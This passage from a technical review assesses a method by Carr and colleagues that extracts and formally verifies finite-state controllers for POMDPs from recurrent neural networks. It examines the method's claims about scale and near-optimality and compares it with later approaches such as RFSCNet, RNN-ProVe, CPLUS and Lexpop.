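The method is not complete. It tests only the controllers that its networks produce, so a failure after the last round does not show that the task is impossible. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, list whether a policy can reach a given probability as undecidable for recurring tasks, even among finite-memory policies. If the number of nodes is also fixed, an algorithm can in principle decide the question by checking whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution, but Carr and colleagues do not solve that problem.

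Finally, the guarantee assumes that the POMDP is correct and that all its probabilities are known. In the grid example of Chakraborty and colleagues, the robot's success probability in the model is 0.729, which meets a requirement of 0.7. If each of the three moves to the right actually succeeds with probability 0.85, the robot's success probability is about 0.61 and it fails the requirement, even though the proof is still valid for the model.

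### Guarantees for uncertain models

Carr, Jansen and Topcu later helped to relax this last assumption. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*, the published version of the 2024 paper discussed above, replace each transition probability with an interval. The goal is a controller whose expected cost stays low even for the worst probabilities in the intervals. Their algorithm, RFSCNet, works as follows:

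1. Pick one POMDP that fits the intervals, train an RNN on it and extract a controller.
2. Compute an upper bound on the controller's expected cost over all probabilities in the intervals.
3. Use a linear program to find a POMDP within the intervals that is bad for this controller, and return to step 1 with it.

The bound in step 2 is conservative because it allows the probabilities for the same state and action to differ between memory nodes, although they would be the same in a fixed environment. If the intervals contain the real probabilities, the true worst case can be better than the bound but not worse.

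Galesloot and colleagues compared RFSCNet with sequential convex programming (SCP), an optimization method that needs the controller's structure in advance. The table shows the worst-case cost bounds, where lower is better. The RFSCNet values are medians of 20 runs with at most nine nodes. The last column is a limit that no controller can beat, computed for an agent that sees the state.

| Benchmark | RFSCNet | SCP, 3 nodes | SCP, 9 nodes | Limit |
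|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 103.91 | 116.03 | 116.58 | 94.24 |
| Avoid | 18.29 | 20.07 | 29.51 | 18.05 |
| Evade | 37.95 | 37.97 | 39.78 | 31.19 |
| Intercept | 47.82 | 31.57 | 101.12 | 16.99 |

RFSCNet was clearly better on Aircraft and Avoid, and about equal to the smaller SCP controller on Evade. On Intercept, which requires gathering information, the smaller SCP controller was much better. SCP did worse with nine nodes than with three on every benchmark, probably because the larger optimization problem has more poor local solutions. RFSCNet was much less sensitive to the memory limit on the two benchmarks where Galesloot and colleagues varied it.

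Like the original method, RFSCNet is sound but not complete. It covers the expected cost of reaching a goal but not general LTL formulas, so it does not yet give the 2021 guarantee for uncertain models.

### Does the method suit only small networks?

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make a different criticism of Carr and colleagues' approach. They write that discretizing the hidden state scales exponentially with its dimension, which restricts the approach to small RNNs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) repeat the point in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* and treat verifying recurrent policies as an open problem. The survey shares two authors with the first paper, so it is not an independent judgment.

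The criticism seems overstated. The limit of 3ᴮ codes depends on the bottleneck's width, which the user chooses separately from the network size. A network with ten times as many hidden units does not need more codes, and the cap of eight nodes can stay the same. Accuracy may suffer with a large network, since a few nodes may not capture everything it remembers. The model checker would then report a poor controller, but the computation would not grow exponentially. Marzari and Marchesini did not test the extraction method, and their networks had only 4 to 32 hidden units.

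Their objection that such methods need an explicit model of the environment is stronger. Without transition probabilities, there is no Markov chain to check.

The survey's classification of the method is also questionable. Marzari and colleagues list it as "step-wise", their term for methods that examine a single decision and ignore what follows, but model checking the induced chain covers entire infinite runs. They label its guarantee "probabilistic", a category they use largely for statistical estimates, but Carr and colleagues calculate the probability from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

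Marzari and Marchesini propose an alternative, RNN-ProVe, which examines the network itself. During training, they record which hidden states occur in which states of the environment, and they train a classifier to recognize feasible combinations. For an environment state of interest, they draw random hidden states, keep those the classifier accepts, and count how often the network chooses an undesired action. They use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples are enough. If the classifier is 99% accurate, about 10,400 accepted samples are enough for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, plus as many again to validate the classifier.

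In a navigation task on a 4×4 grid, the network chose an action leading to a collision in 1.42% of the feasible hidden states, close to the 1.44% that an exact method found. Without the classifier, the estimate was 23.87%, because most of the sampled hidden states could never occur. The figure was 13.37% on an 8×8 grid and 0.79% on a 16×16 grid. The 16×16 result has an error margin of 2.61 percentage points, so the true figure could be several times higher or close to zero.

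Unlike model checking results, these percentages give the share of feasible hidden states that lead to a bad action. A hidden state that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one, so a figure of 1% does not mean that 1% of runs end in a collision. The stated error margin assumes that the classifier is as accurate on randomly drawn hidden states as on its validation data. RNN-ProVe gives evidence about the network without requiring a finite controller, but it cannot show that the network satisfies an LTL specification over whole runs.

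## The experiments, the claims about scale and the later methods

Carr and colleagues (2021) tested the method on six families of problems. The first three below have temporal logic tasks and take place on a square grid of side length c. In these three, the agent observes only which of eight positions around it contain obstacles, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible observations.

- Navigation(c): reach a goal without touching a static obstacle or a randomly moving one.
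- Delivery(c): take an object from G₁ to G₂ in as few steps as possible.
- Slippery(c): the recurring two-goal task described above.
- Maze(c): reach a goal in as few steps as possible while sensing only the adjacent walls.
- Grid(c): reach a corner from a random cell, with no information until arrival.
- RockSample[c, m]: examine m rocks on a grid of side length c, drill the good ones and drive to the exit.

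Each run had ten rounds of retraining, 12 GB of memory and at most 10⁵ seconds (about 28 hours). Carr and colleagues compared the extracted controllers with the handcrafted ones from 2019 and with two existing solvers, PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP. PRISM-POMDP computes bounds from a grid of points covering the space of beliefs. SolvePOMDP, which they describe as point-based, maximizes expected rewards and does not handle temporal logic.

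The table shows selected results. Probabilities and rewards should be high, and costs low.

| Benchmark | Measure | Better solver | Handcrafted | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation(4) | probability | 0.93 in 1,035 s | 0.92 | 0.92 in 160 s |
| Navigation(5) | probability | out of memory | 0.92 | 0.95 in 312 s |
| Navigation(30) | probability | out of memory | 0.95 | 0.97 in 61,350 s |
| Slippery(4) | probability | 0.90 in 5 s | 0.78 | 0.80 in 180 s |
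| Maze(5) | cost | 12.04 in 132 s | 14.40 | 13.29 in 160 s |
| Maze(10) | cost | out of memory | 100.21 | 23.02 in 210 s |
| Grid(5) | cost | 5.42 in 2 s | 6.62 | 5.91 in 250 s |
| Grid(25) | cost | out of memory | 531.05 | 35.32 in 6,514 s |
| RockSample[5,5] | reward | 19.23 in 621 s | 18.40 | 15.00 in 251 s |

Carr and colleagues note that extraction is partly random and that they always took the first result. They report no repeated runs, so differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

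### Three orders of magnitude?

Carr and colleagues (2021) write that the method handles POMDPs with up to millions of states, three orders of magnitude more than comparable approaches. The evidence comes from Navigation, where PRISM-POMDP solves Navigation(4) but runs out of memory at Navigation(5). The new method solves Navigation(30) in about 17 hours and runs out of time at Navigation(40).

Carr and colleagues' results table lists 1,088 states for Navigation(4) and 4,045,840 for Navigation(30), a ratio of about 3,700. Elsewhere they give the number of states as c⁴, since the agent and the moving obstacle can each be in c² cells. That formula gives 256 and 810,000 states, a ratio of about 3,200. The claim of three orders of magnitude therefore holds by either count, but the claim of "millions" holds only by the table's. They do not explain why the two counts differ.

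Carr and colleagues (2020) first made a weaker claim about scale in their conference paper. The largest problem they solved there was Navigation(20), which by their count has 160,000 states, 625 times as many as Navigation(4).

For Navigation(20) and larger grids, the training data came from the 10×10 grid mentioned earlier, so the result depends on having a suitable smaller problem. The guarantee still holds, because the model checker tested each controller on the full grid. But the handcrafted controllers also solved Navigation(30), in 25,191 seconds, less than half the time automatic extraction took. The method therefore scales because it imitates an agent that sees the state and then checks the result, as the 2019 method already did. Automatic extraction raised the probability from 0.95 to 0.97.

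The ratio also depends on the competitor. SolvePOMDP handled Grid(5), with 25 states, but ran out of memory at Grid(10). The extraction method reached Grid(25), with 625 states, so on the grid problems it handled at most 25 times as many states. On RockSample[7,8], with 12,545 states, SolvePOMDP still produced a bound.

SARSOP, a widely used point-based solver, would have been a stronger baseline for the temporal logic tasks. Bouton and colleagues had already applied it to such tasks, including a RockSample problem with 12,545 states in which a rover had to pick up a good rock and reach the exit. SARSOP found a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.990, within 0.001 of the optimum, and the whole computation took 78 seconds.

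This does not show that SARSOP would have solved the large Navigation grids, because the number of states alone is a poor measure of difficulty. In another of Bouton and colleagues' problems, a drone has to avoid a ground agent that it can see only from nearby. The problem has just 2,402 states, but SARSOP reached its memory limit after three and a half hours, before it achieved the target precision. The drone has to consider many possible positions of the ground agent, which makes the beliefs more complicated than in RockSample. Navigation also has a moving obstacle that is often out of sight, so it may be hard for SARSOP for the same reason.

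Carr and colleagues (2021) also did not compare their method with POMCP, which plans by random simulation while the agent acts, or with deep recurrent Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method for networks with memory. They call both comparisons interesting but beyond the scope of the paper. Neither POMCP nor deep recurrent Q-learning provides a proof, but the comparisons would have shown how much performance is lost by using small controllers.

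### Within 2% of the optimum?

Both papers also state that the extracted controllers come within 2% of the optimum, but this is not true in general. In the 2021 results, a solver provides a reference value for 15 problems. The basic version of the method is within 2% of that value on six of them: Navigation(4), Delivery(4), Delivery(5), Maze(1), Grid(3) and Grid(4). The gap is 9% on Grid(5), 10% on Maze(5), 11% on Slippery(4) and 22% on RockSample[5,5].

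The claim does hold on some larger problems where no solver finished. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the 0.98 on Navigation(20) is within about 2% of the optimum, whatever the optimum is. The same reasoning applies to the 0.98 on Slippery(10) and the 0.99 on Slippery(20).

The result for Navigation(10) is less clear, because the 2020 paper reports a probability of 0.90 and the 2021 paper 0.85, yet both report the same running time of 2,561.02 seconds. Carr and colleagues do not explain the change. They could have put the result in context by reporting the highest probability that an agent that sees the state can achieve. This is an upper limit for every policy, and the method already computes it.

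For the large Grid problems, a reference value is easy to work out by hand, although the papers do not do so. Consider a two-node controller that alternates between going up and going right, and assume that a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. If the goal is i columns to the right and j rows up, the agent needs 2j − 1 steps when j > i and 2i steps otherwise. The average over all starting cells except the goal is

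c(8c − 1) / (6(c + 1))

This simple rule gives 2.88, 4.13 and 5.42 for c = 3, 4 and 5, the same values that SolvePOMDP found. For Grid(10) and Grid(25) it gives 11.97 and 31.89. The extracted controllers give 12.92 and 35.32, which are 8% and 11% worse. They also use more memory than the rule. The 2020 paper lists 9 nodes for Grid(10) and 16 for Grid(25).

The extracted controllers are still far better than the handcrafted ones on these problems, so a good memory rule evidently matters more than a large memory. On Grid(25), the handcrafted controller had 24 nodes and a cost of 531.05. On Maze(10), it had 11 nodes and a cost of 100.21, while an extracted controller with 5 nodes had a cost of 23.02.

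RockSample is the exception, because the handcrafted controllers did better on all three instances. The QMDP data lacked rock checks, so Carr and colleagues made the agent check the nearest rock at random times, a fix they call "far from optimal".

### Memory, retraining and the product model

Performance generally improved as the memory limit rose to about 6 to 8, but on Navigation(4) it improved only up to a limit of about 2. It is unclear whether these numbers count nodes or bottleneck units, for the reason given above. More memory helps most where the agent has to remember what it has learned. On RockSample[7,8], the best one-node controller ignores all rocks and drives straight to the exit for a reward of 10. With more memory, the reward rises to 19.53.

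Retraining brought little improvement after about eight rounds. As the policies improved, the number of critical states fell. Carr and colleagues conclude that retraining on counterexamples works, but they did not compare it with retraining on the same amount of ordinary data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more data of any kind.

On Navigation(5), training took 66% of the total time, extracting the controller and building the Markov chain took 26%, and model checking took 0.7%. Checking every candidate therefore takes little time on a small problem. On larger problems, building and checking the chain takes a larger share of the time, and Carr and colleagues name this as the main reason for the timeouts on Navigation(40).

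The product model raised the probability from 0.80 to 0.85 on Slippery(4) and from 0.89 to 0.91 on Slippery(5), but the end-component problem puts these results in doubt. The product model made no difference on the two larger Slippery grids. On Delivery, where the check is sound, it saved at most 0.09 steps out of about 8. It did not help on Navigation, as expected for a task with a single "until", and it ran out of time on Navigation(30).

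Carr and colleagues put the extra computation time at "approximately 150%". In their table, the increase on Delivery and Slippery ranges from 11% to 132% and averages about 45%. They may have meant that the time rose to about 150% of its original value.

### Searching for controllers without a network

Other researchers have since developed ways to find controllers without training a network. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022) presents a search that evaluates whole families of controllers together and adds memory step by step. The tool PAYNT implements this kind of search.

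Chakraborty and colleagues tested PAYNT with a limit of ten minutes per problem. It was fast when a tiny controller was enough, finding a satisfying one-node controller in 0.05 seconds on a rover task with 332 states. But in a hallway with 16 states, it needed a five-node controller, which took 1.44 seconds to find, and in a hallway with 24 states it found no satisfying controller.

The number of candidates explains this sudden failure. A deterministic controller with k nodes picks an action and a next node for every pair of node and observation, so with |A| actions and |Z| observations there are (|A| · k)^(k · |Z|) controllers. With four actions and three observations, this is 262,144 for two nodes and about 3 × 10¹⁹ for five. PAYNT can reject many candidates at once, but eventually there are too many to search. A trained network avoids this search because it provides one memory structure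 directly.

Chakraborty and colleagues' own method, CPLUS, also proposes a structure, but it learns from a planner instead of a network. It queries the planner for the action to take after particular histories and builds a controller that matches the planner's choices. Storm then checks the controller. If the check fails, CPLUS searches the failing runs for a history after which the controller and the planner choose different actions, and uses it to refine the controller. Because these counterexamples are histories of observations and actions, they avoid the contradictory data that can arise when Carr and colleagues restart runs from hidden states.

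One test task requires the robot to go right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none. On random 20×20 grids where the robot had to stay safe with probability above 0.5, PAYNT succeeded in four of five cases and CPLUS in none. CPLUS also slows as the number of observations grows. The main tests had at most 66 observations, far fewer than the 256 in Navigation, so its performance on Carr and colleagues' benchmarks is hard to predict.

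CPLUS will eventually find a correct controller if the planner follows a policy that a finite controller can represent and that meets the safety threshold with a small margin. This is a theoretical advantage, since Carr and colleagues prove nothing comparable about their loop. But a controller extracted by the 2021 method has a guarantee from the model checker, just like a controller from CPLUS, so Chakraborty and colleagues are wrong to write that the method does "not provide formal guarantees".

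### Lexpop: reinforcement learning before extraction

The closest successor to the method is Lexpop, which Hudák and colleagues, including Jansen, presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026. It keeps the sequence of training, extraction and model checking but replaces the first two components:

1. Reinforcement learning trains an LSTM network in 256 parallel simulations of the POMDP. The network learns from the rewards of its own actions instead of imitating an agent that sees the state, so it can discover that gathering information is worthwhile.
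2. One of two procedures extracts a controller from runs of the network. Alergia, an automata-learning algorithm, arranges the runs in a tree of histories and merges those after which the network behaves in statistically similar ways. The alternative, called SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first while choosing its memory from a fixed number of nodes.
3. Storm computes the exact value of the controller in the POMDP.

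SIG addresses several weaknesses of the quantized bottleneck. The user sets the number of nodes directly, and the memory rule can randomize. The transition table also has no missing cells, because Hudák and colleagues compute it from the second network, as Galesloot and colleagues did with theirs.

To use reinforcement learning, Hudák and colleagues had to design additional training rewards and discount later rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step. A factor of 0.99 changed which policy was best, and 0.999 made training unstable. Storm evaluates the final controller by the original, undiscounted objective, so these choices affect only the quality of the candidate controllers.

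The main competitor was SAYNT, a solver from *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) that combines controller search with approximate exploration of beliefs. SAYNT had 30 minutes per problem, while Lexpop took about 23 minutes for training and 2 to 8 for extraction. The Lexpop values below are averages over the middle half of ten runs, and higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | States | SAYNT | Lexpop network (simulated) | Lexpop controller (SIG, 3 nodes) |
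|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Lexpop did best on the five largest problems, and extraction with SIG never lost more than about 5% of the network's value. This is good evidence for the idea behind Carr and colleagues' method, since three nodes were enough to preserve most of what the networks had learned. Alergia gave similar or slightly worse values, often with larger controllers, and in the worst case verification took six times as long.

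SAYNT was clearly better on rocks-16. Hudák and colleagues say it does well on small models because it makes full use of the model. On the largest models, it mostly could not improve on its initial memoryless policy.

In a version of Lexpop for finite families of POMDPs, small controllers could not always match the original network. On one large obstacle-avoidance problem, the controller fell further behind as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues gave the imitating network a real-valued memory instead of discrete nodes, it matched the original, so the restriction to discrete memory had caused the gap.

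Unlike the 2021 method, Lexpop has no feedback loop for a single POMDP. It trains once, extracts once and reports the value, without critical states, an entropy test or retraining. It also covers only the probability of reaching a target and the reward collected on the way, whereas the 2021 method aims to handle general LTL formulas.

Hudák and colleagues credit Carr and colleagues as the first to extract verified POMDP controllers from RNNs. But they call the approach "simplistic" because it trains the network on MDP policies, and they criticize its limited control over controller size. They could not run it, so there is no direct comparison. They also write that Lexpop scales to larger POMDPs, but the published state counts do not support this. Lexpop's largest single POMDP has 520,000 states, fewer than either published count for Navigation(30). Lexpop does handle far more observations,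 up to 158,000 compared with 256. It also takes about half an hour instead of 17 hours and does not need a smaller version of the problem to train on.
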